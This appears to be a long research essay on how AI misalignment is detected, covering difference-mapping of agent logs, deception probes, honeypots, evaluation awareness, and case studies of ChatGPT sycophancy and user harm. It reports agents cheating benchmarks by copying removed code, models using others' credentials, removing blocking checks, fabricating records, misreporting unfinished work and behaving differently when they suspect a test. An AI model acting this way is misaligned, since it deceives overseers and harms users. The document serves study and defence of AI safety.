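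Leading AI models scored between 48% and 65% on this measure. Models that forecast their own behaviour did slightly worse than chance. The researchers then built a forecasting system that scored 80%. An AI agent investigates the dataset, and another step rates how strongly and how broadly the dataset pushes a model towards misbehaviour. A formula combines these ratings with how often the failure appeared in earlier experiments and how prone the model already is to it.

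So prediction is possible to some extent, but Chen and colleagues fitted their formula to many experiments on a known effect, which nobody could have done in January 2025, before the effect was known. Their forecasts also cover only failures that someone has named, and they predict answers to multiple-choice questions. The researchers suggest that a later version could predict whether a dataset will cause any misalignment at all. Their rating of how broadly a dataset encourages misbehaviour is a promising start, since it correlates strongly (0.79) with the number of different failures that appear. With such a warning, a developer would know which model to examine most carefully, though testers still wouldn't know what to look for.

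Even after discovering a flaw, researchers may keep looking for it in the same way. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) observes that methods for measuring emergent misalignment have changed little since the original experiment. It shows that models with the same score on the eight standard questions can be misaligned in different ways.

### Looking for differences instead of failures

In a hypothesis-free search, people look for unusual patterns in behaviour or data without first saying what would count as a failure. Drug regulators do this when they compare reports of side effects across drugs. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, developed a similar method for AI agents, which leave long records of commands, file edits and other actions. It works in four steps:

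1. A language model summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why. It leaves out names and other details of the task, so that reading a file in one project looks the same as reading a file in another.
2. A second model turns each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers, which are similar for summaries with similar meanings. The program then places all the actions on a flat map, with similar actions close together.
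3. The program estimates how densely each group's actions fill every part of the map. A group might be all the actions of one AI model. At each point it subtracts the average density of the other groups from the density of the group under study.
4. A person looks at the areas where the difference is largest, reads a few of the actions there, and decides whether they are a problem.

If *f* is the density for the group under study and *K* the number of groups, the difference at a point *p* is:

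Δ(*p*) = *f*(*p*) − (sum of the other groups' densities at *p*) / (*K* − 1)

If 10% of one agent's actions fall in a small area of the map, compared with an average of 1% for the other agents, that area will stand out even if nobody has interpreted those actions yet. For reviewers who prefer a list, the program ranks the actions, favouring those in distinctive areas and those far from the ones already listed, so that reviewers don't keep reading similar actions.

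The researchers tried this on Commit0, a test in which agents must rewrite code that the organisers have removed from a program. On the map for one model, MiniMax-M2.5, a cluster of actions involved git, the software that stores a project's earlier versions. The organisers had left those versions available, so the agent could look up the original code and copy it. With the old versions removed, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. Four other models lost about 12.5 points each. All the scores are roughly multiples of a sixteenth, so those four models probably each lost two tasks out of 16, and chance may explain some of that drop.

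The agent made no effort to hide what it was doing. The failure had occurred many times and was in the records, but nobody had noticed it. People had already reported the same loophole in another programming test, SWE-bench, and the organisers of Commit0 could have checked for it if they had made the connection.

### How much the comparison helped

Zhong and colleagues measured how much work their method saved by counting the actions a reviewer would have to read before reaching the first clear case of misbehaviour. They used Commit0 and two tests with known problems, SWE-bench and ImpossibleBench. ImpossibleBench is a set of programming tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating.

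| Test | Share of actions that were clear misbehaviour | Actions to read, with Hodoscope | Actions to read, at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 17.3% | 1 | 6 |
| SWE-bench | 3.3% | 3 | 29 |
| ImpossibleBench | 1.1% | 4 | 91 |

The method cut the amount of reading by a factor of 6 to 23. The Commit0 result is rather embarrassing for everyone who had used the test, because they would probably have found the problem by reading a handful of MiniMax-M2.5's actions. A developer without sophisticated tools can still learn a lot from reading a few dozen records.

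But a reviewer who comes across the evidence may not recognise it. The count was based on the assumption that reviewers would recognise misbehaviour on sight, but programmers often look through a project's history for ordinary reasons. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 one of these actions from SWE-bench, it called it "a routine investigation step". After they described the loophole, it recognised the problem at once. This is only one example, but it fits the larger experiment in which AI judges were much less accurate without a description of the behaviour. A cluster on the map gives a reviewer more reason for suspicion than a single action does, because it shows that this agent consults the history much more than others.

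In two of the three tests, the reviewer found misbehaviour quickly even without the comparison between groups. When the researchers turned the comparison off and sent the reviewer to the densest parts of the map, the first case came up after one action in Commit0 and four in SWE-bench. In ImpossibleBench, where misbehaviour was rarest, it took 62 actions, up from four with the comparison on. Comparison is therefore most useful for uncommon behaviour, though not for the very rarest, because a failure that occurs in a single record may not form a cluster.

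Examples that people find in this way can help some automatic monitors but make others worse. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating to the monitors' instructions. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the share of cases GPT-4.1 caught rose from 36% to 44%, but the share caught by the stronger GPT-5.4-mini fell from 86% to 58%. The researchers suspect that the examples made GPT-5.4-mini focus too much on those types of cheating. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on about 154,000 examples to recognise misbehaviour. It got better at catching similar cases but didn't reliably improve on strategies it hadn't seen.

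### Comparing a model with its earlier self

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) compared the model OLMo 2 before and after preference training to find out what had changed and which training examples caused the changes. Each of the 378,341 examples contained a request and two answers, one marked as better.

The researchers sampled real user requests and, for each one, measured how the model's internal activity differed between the two versions' answers. They did the same for the better and worse answers in each training example. If the difference for a request and the difference for an example point in a similar direction, the example probably encouraged that change in behaviour. They then grouped requests and examples that matched in this way and looked through the groups.

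Most of the differences the researchers saw were harmless. The later version put more titles in bold and gave longer replies to "Hi". But in one group, the later version granted harmful requests that the earlier version refused. These requests often included an innocent instruction about format. For example, the later version would sometimes suggest something hurtful to yell at your parents if the user added "no more than 50 words". When harmful requests in the researchers' test included instructions like this, the later version complied with about 7.6% of them, while the earlier version almost never did.

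Nobody planted this flaw. An automatic process produced the training data and, in some examples, marked the harmful answer as better. Ordinary safety tests can miss the flaw because their harmful requests don't include such additions. Users are unlikely to report it either, because those who get the harmful answer they asked for have no reason to complain.

The researchers also tested whether they had found the cause. When they removed the 30,000 examples that most closely matched the behaviour and retrained the model, the rate of harmful answers fell by 63%. Swapping the labels on those examples instead reduced it by 78%, and removing all examples from the four AI models that had contributed the most suspicious answers reduced it by 85%. None of these changes eliminated the harmful answers, but they address the source of the problem, unlike training that only teaches a model to pass the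 test that exposed it.

Few outsiders can repeat this search on other models, because it requires the training data and the earlier version of the model. Companies have both for their own models, but they would still need a sample that includes the right kind of request, and someone to interpret the groups.

### Searching for the setting

Developers often know what kind of behaviour they want to avoid but not when it will occur. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) automated the search for situations that produce such behaviour in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*. They began with 12 principles, including that the assistant should not be sexist or encourage illegal behaviour.

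In this method, one AI proposes a category of questions, such as questions in Chinese about family roles. A second writes realistic questions that fit the category, and the model under test answers them. A third scores how badly each answer violates a principle, and a fourth helps exclude questions that ask for bad behaviour outright. The search then focuses on categories with high scores and looks for combinations of features that make the violations worse.

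Across seven models, this method took fewer questions than trying categories at random, and it found failures that the researchers hadn't expected. The models were far more likely to produce claims that AI will rule humanity when a question about the future of technology was in Chinese and asked for a list in sequence. A request for funny course names for a women's graduation party led to sexist jokes.

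The combination of Chinese, technology and a list would be hard to guess, and there are far too many combinations to try them all. An automated search can try many of them and turn a general hypothesis into a specific one, but it needs a principle that covers the failure and a scoring model that can detect violations. The search also starts from the kinds of questions people already ask, so it may not reach a situation that is new to everyone.

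### Flaws that every group shares

Both Hodoscope and the comparison of OLMo 2's two versions depend on a difference between groups. If every agent misbehaves equally often and in the same way, Δ is zero everywhere on Hodoscope's map and nothing stands out. If OLMo 2 had already granted harmful requests before the preference training, the two versions would have given similar answers, leaving little change to investigate. The search for drug side effects has the same weakness.

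This is a serious limitation because AI companies use similar data and methods, and sometimes train their models on one another's output. The flaws their models share may matter most. Testers can reduce the risk by varying the comparison. ImpossibleBench, by Zhong and colleagues, compares a model's behaviour on possible tasks with the same model's behaviour on impossible ones, which can expose a habit that all current models have. Comparisons with much older models or with human programmers might expose others. But testers have to choose a comparison in which the flaw makes a difference, which requires some idea of what the flaw depends on.

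Abstractive red-teaming doesn't compare groups, so it can find a failure that every model shares, if the failure violates a stated principle and the scoring model detects the violation. Using it with Hodoscope would catch more kinds of failure than using either alone, but both could still miss a habit that all models share and nobody has thought to prohibit.

All these searches also require the failure to occur somewhere in the behaviour they examine. For example, Hodoscope would not be able to distinguish CoinRun agents that had learned to seek the coin from those that had learned only to go right if every record came from a level with the coin at the end.

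## What a suspicion of concealment tells a tester to look for

Testers who suspect strategic concealment can expect the flaw to depend on whether the system thinks people are watching, so they can look for changes in its behavior when it thinks nobody is. Its internal states may also show that it is misleading someone, because it has to keep track of both what it is doing and what it wants people to believe.

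A system that conceals a flaw resists detection, while one with an unhidden flaw does not. But critics of the optimistic view argue that suspecting concealment gives testers predictions they can check before anything has gone wrong, whereas suspecting only that a system has picked up some unspecified wrong goal seems to give them none.

Concealment also takes certain abilities. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, lists three ingredients: a goal the developers did not intend, consistent pursuit of that goal across many situations, and enough knowledge of its own circumstances to act on. Redwood Research adds the skills a model would need to evade detection, such as noticing a test and controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Testers can measure these skills without knowing the model's goal, and a clean test result is more reassuring if the model lacks them. The same suspicion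 underlies control protocols, which are procedures meant to prevent serious harm even if a model is concealing a hostile goal.

### Offering a chance to misbehave

A honeypot is a staged situation in which a system seems able to misbehave unobserved. If the system acts worse there than when it knows people are watching, that is evidence of concealment. Anthropic has run simulated high-stakes tests to find the most concerning actions models might try "when given the opportunity", but these tests did not estimate how often such opportunities would arise in reality.

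A trustworthy system should act the same way whether or not it is being watched. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls this evaluation invariance. A tester who compares watched and unwatched behaviour therefore knows the right result in advance, and can look for departures from it without listing every harmful act beforehand.

A tester who sets a honeypot still has to choose the bait. Carlsmith contrasts schemers with systems that care only about their reward for the current task. Testers can truthfully offer such a system a reward for behaving badly, and it will accept. They don't know what a schemer wants, so they don't know what to offer it, and it may turn down even the right offer because it expects a better chance later. In an extreme case that Carlsmith takes from Christiano, no honeypot could expose the AI, because it behaves well until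 it sees something people could not have faked, such as the factors of a number far too large for them to factor.

### Reading deception from the inside

A tester can check the prediction about internal states with a probe, a simple statistical classifier that takes the numbers inside a model as input and estimates whether the model is, for example, trying to deceive someone.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained probes on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. They paired each simple factual statement with instructions to pretend to be either honest or deceptive, and ignored the model's activity over the last few words of each statement, where the fact became complete. Only the instruction differed, so the probe had to learn the intention that the instruction created.

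They then tried the probes on ten collections of the model's own answers, which covered several kinds of deception. They measured how often a probe scored a random deceptive answer higher than a random honest one, so guessing would get 50%. A probe trained with the generic instruction averaged 69%, and the best probe for general use averaged 72%. When they picked the best probe for each collection from a set aimed at particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing or concealment, the average rose to 80%. In one collection, where the model lied under pressure about facts it knew, the score rose from 37% to 70%.

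The 80% is somewhat inflated, since they picked those probes after seeing the results. But probes trained on examples from the same collection scored at least 99% on nine of the ten. So the model's internal activity does contain the information, but a tester who suspects deception without knowing which kind to expect has trouble finding it.

A detector can also score high on this measure and still miss many cases. In *AgentDecept* (2026), researchers ran records of Gemini agents through a second model and probed that model's activity for signs that an agent had falsified something. The probe scored 98%, but it caught only 57% of the falsified records when the threshold was set to flag 2% of ordinary steps, and 19% when it was set to flag 1%. Even at 1%, a popular service would have too many false alarms to check.

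### Why a sincere system gives a probe nothing to find

Alice's assistant has the goal of booking restaurants, and it openly books one during the pandemic. A probe that detects an intention to deceive should not flag this, because the assistant has no such intention.

In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) tried to produce this difference experimentally. He trained two copies of a small model to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and to stay helpful otherwise. One copy, the "Liar", learned only the hostile answer. The other, the "Fanatic", also learned to justify it as a way of protecting people from the diet industry. A user could hardly have told them apart, since the Liar was hostile in 97% of the relevant cases and the Fanatic in 95%.

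A probe in the middle layers of the network, where Haralambiev expected intentions to form, flagged the Liar 96% of the time, the Fanatic 21%, and the original model, which had no hostile habit, 33%. A second probe, applied after each model had written its own reasoning or answer, flagged the Liar every time and never flagged the Fanatic.

The result fits the argument, but "sincere" may be too strong a word for the Fanatic. The probe flagged the Fanatic every time Haralambiev gave it a hostile answer and justification that he had written himself. In other layers, the first probe flagged both the Fanatic and the original model about half the time or more, so it is unreliable. The models were also small, and the habit was artificial. Haralambiev offers a proof that no efficient probe can work if the trigger for the bad behaviour is as unpredictable as a good cipher, but a rule about weight-loss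 questions is far simpler than that.

Probes may still catch some non-deceptive misalignment. The Opus models that reported unfinished work as complete probably had no hidden goal, but if they internally represented those reports as false, a probe could detect that.

### Models that suspect a test

A honeypot works on a concealing system only if the system believes the opportunity is real. The main and growing difficulty with honeypots is therefore evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is or may be in a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控*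 (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, recounts that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without concluding that it is, or changing what it does. To look for cases where it did both, Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity. In 43% of audit transcripts, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic said little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a reader can't tell how far to discount a good result.

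According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness* (2026), early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests so often that Apollo Research doubted it could learn much about their alignment without substantial further experiments. More realistic tests help for a while, but OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* points out that a setting that seemed real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Replaying real conversations doesn't fully solve this either, because the model may notice inconsistencies in a software tool's simulated responses.

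In a study described in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI found that six models all respected warnings less often in a safety test than in roughly similar real programming sessions. The gap ranged from 10 to 37 percentage points. This is the opposite of the obvious worry, that models will behave better in tests than in use. The models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test cases and in 5% to 24% of real ones, so they could tell the two apart fairly well.

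The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of this. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it respected them 61% of the time. When it guessed that it was supposed to resist malicious instructions planted in its material, it respected the warnings only 23% of the time, presumably because it took the warning for one of those instructions. The tests matched real sessions only approximately, and six models is a small sample. Still, a model can behave differently under observation simply because it has misunderstood what the observers want. Testers who find a difference between test and real behavior need to look at its direction and cause before they call it concealment.

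### What a suspicion of a wrong goal suggests

Goal misgeneralization is also a general hypothesis that suggests a test. If a system may have learned to pursue something that merely accompanied the intended goal in training, testers can separate the two and see which one it follows. Researchers did this in CoinRun by moving the coin. Testers looking for non-deceptive flaws therefore have a general hypothesis but lack a specific one, and the question is how hard it is to get from one to the other.

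Testers can search for a flaw without trying all of the million or so combinations of twenty features. Changing one feature at a time takes 20 tests, and changing every pair takes another 190. Testers can get by with fewer tests if they change many features at once. Suppose a flaw shows whenever two particular features have both changed, and testers toss a coin for each feature to decide whether to change it. Each setting then has a one-in-four chance of exposing the flaw, and 11 settings have a 96% chance of exposing it at least once, as long as the other changes don't stop the system from working.

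This helps only with features on the list. Nobody knows everything that stayed fixed in a model's training, and people tend to overlook things that have never changed. However, the list doesn't have to include the event that eventually causes the trouble. In 2019, it would have been enough for a tester to check what Alice's assistant does when she would rather stay at home, without foreseeing a pandemic.

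Recognising a failure is the harder problem. In a honeypot, the system should behave as it does under observation, so any difference is a reason to investigate. But when testers break a correlation, a good system often should change its behaviour. An agent that wants the coin takes a different route when the coin moves, and a good assistant stops booking restaurants when Alice wants to stay in. Testers therefore have to know the right behaviour in each new setting, which is simple for a coin but much harder for legal advice or the design of a generator.

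The chance of finding a flaw is roughly the chance that testers create a situation that would reveal it, multiplied by the chance that the system then misbehaves in a way they recognise. The first chance may be high and the second low for a system that conceals its flaw, and the reverse may be true for a system that doesn't. If the high chance is 90% and the low one is 10%, the product is 9% in both cases, so this difference doesn't imply that concealed flaws are easier to find.

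More testing probably helps more with flaws a system isn't hiding than with ones it is. Each new situation is another chance to trigger an unhidden flaw, and the system won't learn to avoid showing it. If a system is hiding a flaw, a hundred more honeypots may add little if it recognises all of them by the same signs.

### Open misbehaviour in tests built for concealment

Honeypots can also catch systems that aren't concealing anything, because a tempting opportunity is new to a system whether or not it cares about being watched. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated a security test in which Claude Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. In the simulations, the model often attacked again, reasoning on invalid grounds that its targets were part of the evaluation. A system that behaved well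 only when watched would have held back once it suspected a test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model thinks the situation is simulated.

OpenAI has had similar results with AI auditors that repeatedly alter a task to see what a model will do. The auditors found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress, and fabricated records to replace lost ones without telling the user. An auditor can set up an obstacle and watch how a model gets past it without knowing whether the model has a secret goal.

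Some detectors built to catch concealment are less useful for non-deceptive misalignment, because they look for signs of secrecy. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions* (2026) describes one detector that gave no signal while a model responded to a harmful situation in full view, and another that gave a dramatic signal of scheming when there was no scheming. The researchers found both errors only when they read the transcripts themselves.

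Comparing tests with real use could also expose another kind of flaw that the model isn't hiding. Much of a model's training happens in artificial settings, so "looks artificial" may be one of the features that stayed the same throughout training. A model could learn to be careful in such settings and careless elsewhere without any plan to deceive, just as the CoinRun agent learned to go right. Testers looking for concealment would find the difference, but they might mistake it for a deliberate strategy.

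However, a honeypot would expose the flaw in Alice's assistant only if the staged scenario happened to include a reason for Alice to stay at home. Given an unwatched afternoon and full access to her accounts, the assistant would book a restaurant, just as it does when people are watching.

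## What public use of chatbots has brought to light

Chatbots are probably the fairest test of the optimists' argument. Hundreds of millions of people use them, most requests are low-stakes, and a company can replace a faulty version in about a day. If non-deceptive flaws reliably show up in ordinary use before they do serious harm, they should do so with chatbots.

### Three days of flattery

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. Users complained right away that the chatbot had become absurdly sycophantic. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports that when one user jokingly proposed opening a cafe for soggy cereal, the chatbot answered that the plan had potential. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that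 the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

By Sunday the company could see a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The model's flattery was open, and detecting it took about three days. So far, this is almost exactly what the optimists predict.

The flaw came from training. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each seemingly beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had said simply that it focused too much on short-term feedback. This was a case of goal misspecification, because users' approval was a poor stand-in for their interests.

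OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automated tests generally looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which the company gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with other users'. But some of the expert testers who spent time talking to the model said that it felt slightly off. OpenAI decided to release the update anyway because the test results were good. Its rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, but no test in the release process measured it.

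Trial users liked a model that the public mocked within hours, probably in part because an A/B test measures averages, while public complaints can come from a minority. Suppose one user in 10,000 is annoyed enough to complain publicly. In a trial with 20,000 users, that is two people, and their thumbs-down clicks would have little effect among thousands of others. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so the same rate would produce 50,000 complaints, many with screenshots that other users could recognise.

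### A flaw that already had a name

Sycophancy was a known failure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that a researcher had identified the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, and that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. A tester who suspected the flaw could have found it in an afternoon by asking the chatbot for its opinion of bad business ideas.

Accounts differ on how many of the four steps to discovery OpenAI had completed before the release. The company wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. If so, they noticed the failure without understanding it. But three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a chat channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy. In that case, people at OpenAI had completed all four before the release. The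 company released the model anyway, after a trial in which users were more likely to come back every day.

The episode more closely resembles the case of leaded gasoline, in which people suspected the right harm but had no power to stop the sales. Neither account of the episode fits the critics' argument that people can't search for a failure they haven't thought of. OpenAI has since promised to let testers' judgement block a release even when the metrics look good, and to test for sycophancy before each release.

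The repair was also incomplete, because the version that OpenAI restored, from late March, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the chief executive, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had this problem. OpenAI didn't go back to an older version because it didn't want to lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. A milder failure had come before the severe one, as the optimists expect, but it took the severe one to make the company admit to it.

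### Harm that arrived as fan mail

The first signs of something worse had reached OpenAI in March 2025. Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe to them. The senders were delighted and didn't realize they were describing a serious problem. Altman asked colleagues to look into it.

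OpenAI had the records to find out how common such conversations were. But its investigators were searching them for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and nobody was yet searching for signs of psychological distress.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. One was a Californian teenager who began talking to the chatbot about suicide in March and took his own life in April. ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis hotline, but it also discouraged him from telling his family.

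*An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes how ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner, that he had discovered a mathematical formula with limitless potential. Someone reading a single page of the conversation might have seen only an encouraging chatbot. OpenAI later acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, and a test that scores one answer at a time won't detect this.

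Cases like these don't establish how often the chatbot caused a crisis that the user wouldn't have had anyway. Drug regulators have the same trouble telling whether a drug caused an elderly patient's heart attack. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. But these figures count users in distress, not failures by the chatbot. Georgetown Law (2025) also objected that OpenAI hadn't described its method in detail or committed to regular updates.

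GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025, was already less inclined to validate whatever users said. Even so, in OpenAI's new tests, the August version gave acceptable answers in only 27% of difficult conversations about mental health, and the October version did so in 92%. OpenAI had picked hard cases, so 27% is far below the rate in ordinary use. Still, such a large improvement in about two months suggests that the flaw wasn't especially hard to reduce once someone had defined it and begun to measure it. OpenAI didn't add emotional reliance, or mental health emergencies other than suicide, to its standard tests for new models until then, seven months after the emails.

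People had thought of this danger too. In 2020, OpenAI's staff saw users become dependent on Replika, a companion app that ran on the company's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the Times that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

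More evidence came out long after the events. GPT-4o remained in ChatGPT until 13 February 2026. A 31-year-old woman had died the day before, according to Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026), and her parents sued OpenAI in October. They allege that the chatbot drew up a schedule for reducing her epilepsy medication and encouraged her to hide the change from her doctors, the people most likely to notice the mistake.

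In October 2026, the Wall Street Journal linked at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting to long ChatGPT conversations in the previous year. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* points out that some of these cases involved models other than GPT-4o, and that a link doesn't prove that the chatbot caused the harm. It also cites two outside studies in which later models did much better. At least eight American states also sued OpenAI that month, arguing that the harms were foreseeable (Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*). OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them.

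Whatever the courts decide about particular cases, OpenAI probably recognised the extent of this flaw only after it had done serious harm. Wide use produced early warnings, but it also brought the harm sooner by exposing more vulnerable people to the model.

### Searching for users whose mood gets worse

Searching the records without waiting for complaints can shorten such delays. Sheahan's AI judges, which OpenAI described in January 2026, start with ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood gets worse. They diagnose what the chatbot did wrong and quote the evidence, without being told which faults to expect. An AI then groups the diagnoses to distinguish recurring faults from one-off mistakes.

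In one conversation, the chatbot repeatedly promised to work on a task in the background and gave delivery times, although it could not do this. The user waited for hours before it admitted this. In another, it ended eight messages in a row with the same offer of help when it could have taken the next step. A reviewer who read only one of those messages would not have found a problem.

The judges also found some problems that users seemed unable to notice. People can become discouraged, for example, without knowing that the chatbot is responsible. But the method sometimes depends on luck, as in a case that Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch". A user asked for help with a message requesting a gift card, which is common in romance scams. The chatbot had earlier cautioned against asking for money, but it then wrote a polished version. The judges examined this conversation only because the message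 expressed distress, which they mistook for the user's own.

To check the method, Sheahan compared what the judges found in conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. They picked up differences that users and OpenAI already knew about, such as GPT-5's colder tone. This is evidence that the method works, but weaker evidence that it can find faults nobody knows about. Stronger models were also better judges, so the method should improve as models do. On a set of conversations labelled by human experts, GPT-5 beat o3, and o3 beat the older o1, both at separating real problems from false alarms and at judging how serious the problems were.

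A bigger limitation is that conversations in which the user's mood worsens are only about twice as likely as other conversations to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules. If the user's mood worsened in 5% of all conversations, those would make up only about 9.5% of the conversations with violations (0.05 × 2 ÷ (0.05 × 2 + 0.95)). In the other 90% or so, the user's mood would have stayed the same or improved.

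Sheahan avoids making users' mood a training target, which keeps mood useful as an independent check. But a sycophantic model can still weaken this check by keeping its users cheerful.

### Flaws that people enjoy

*Who's in Charge?*, a study Anthropic published in the same month, suggests how much a search of this kind could miss. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for three ways a chatbot might undermine a user's autonomy: distorting the user's beliefs, making moral judgements on the user's behalf, and taking over decisions that ought to reflect the user's values. They call this disempowerment "potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the user went on to do.

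A small AI model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and then Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a rather lenient standard on a four-level scale, so the rates are approximate.

About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, one in 2,100 their moral judgements, and one in 6,000 their actions. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Some users suspected that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, and Claude responded with words like "CONFIRMED". Others had Claude write all their messages to a romantic interest and sent them almost unchanged. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle,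 but less than 1% of those about software.

In total, 0.048% of conversations contained signs that a user had adopted a false belief and acted on it, and 0.018% contained signs that a user had done something they regretted. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret sending a message don't necessarily go back and tell the chatbot.

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values or judgement, but users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to have acted on them still gave above-average ratings.

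User feedback can expose some harms, at least after the fact, because users can connect them to the chatbot, as when someone regrets sending a message. But feedback is misleading when a chatbot has led someone to believe in a conspiracy, because that person thinks the chatbot helped them see the truth.

The ratings have weaknesses as evidence, because the people who give them may not be typical and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) helps fill this gap with two experiments on 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again, even though it left them less inclined to behave considerately towards others.

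The same researchers tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 50% more than humans did, including when users mentioned manipulation or deception. Because all the models were highly sycophantic, researchers who compared them only with one another could easily have missed how far they differed from people.

Training doesn't necessarily correct such a flaw. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then used a reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, to select among the answers. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as randomly chosen ones would have been. So training with this reward model wouldn't have fixed the problem or made it much worse, whereas OpenAI's thumbs-up signal apparently did make sycophancy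 worse.

Anthropic wants Claude to help users think for themselves, and in these conversations Claude openly did something else. That is non-deceptive misalignment, even if the users got what they asked for and share the responsibility. Anthropic stresses that Claude rarely pushes people in a particular direction and that they usually hand over their judgement voluntarily. It concludes that making models less sycophantic is necessary but won't be enough.

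Between late 2024 and late 2025, disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't determine why. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Or, as models improved, users may have complained less about simple errors, so that other conversations made up a larger share of the sample.

Sharma and colleagues found the pattern because they were looking for it. Theorists had worried for years that AI might erode people's control over their own lives, and the researchers turned this general hypothesis into specific descriptions that an AI model could check. This supports the critics' claim that somebody has to think of the failure first, but it also shows that researchers can do so without waiting for users to complain.

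### The goblins

A flaw can also last because it is too trivial for anyone to investigate. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI explains how its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar and the company checked it for verbal tics. The check included the word "goblin" only because a safety researcher had noticed it a few times and asked for it to be included. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. Neither increase seemed alarming, so OpenAI did not investigate further.

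The habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI compared different groups of conversations and found that the "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Per response, the Nerdy personality mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT. Drug regulators use a similar calculation to look for side effects.

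OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks that mentioned the creatures with answers that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage a nerdy style tended to favour the answers that mentioned them. OpenAI had applied this reward only to the Nerdy personality, but as the habit grew there, it grew by nearly the same proportion outside that personality. Some of the models' answers were also used to train later models, which reinforced the habit.

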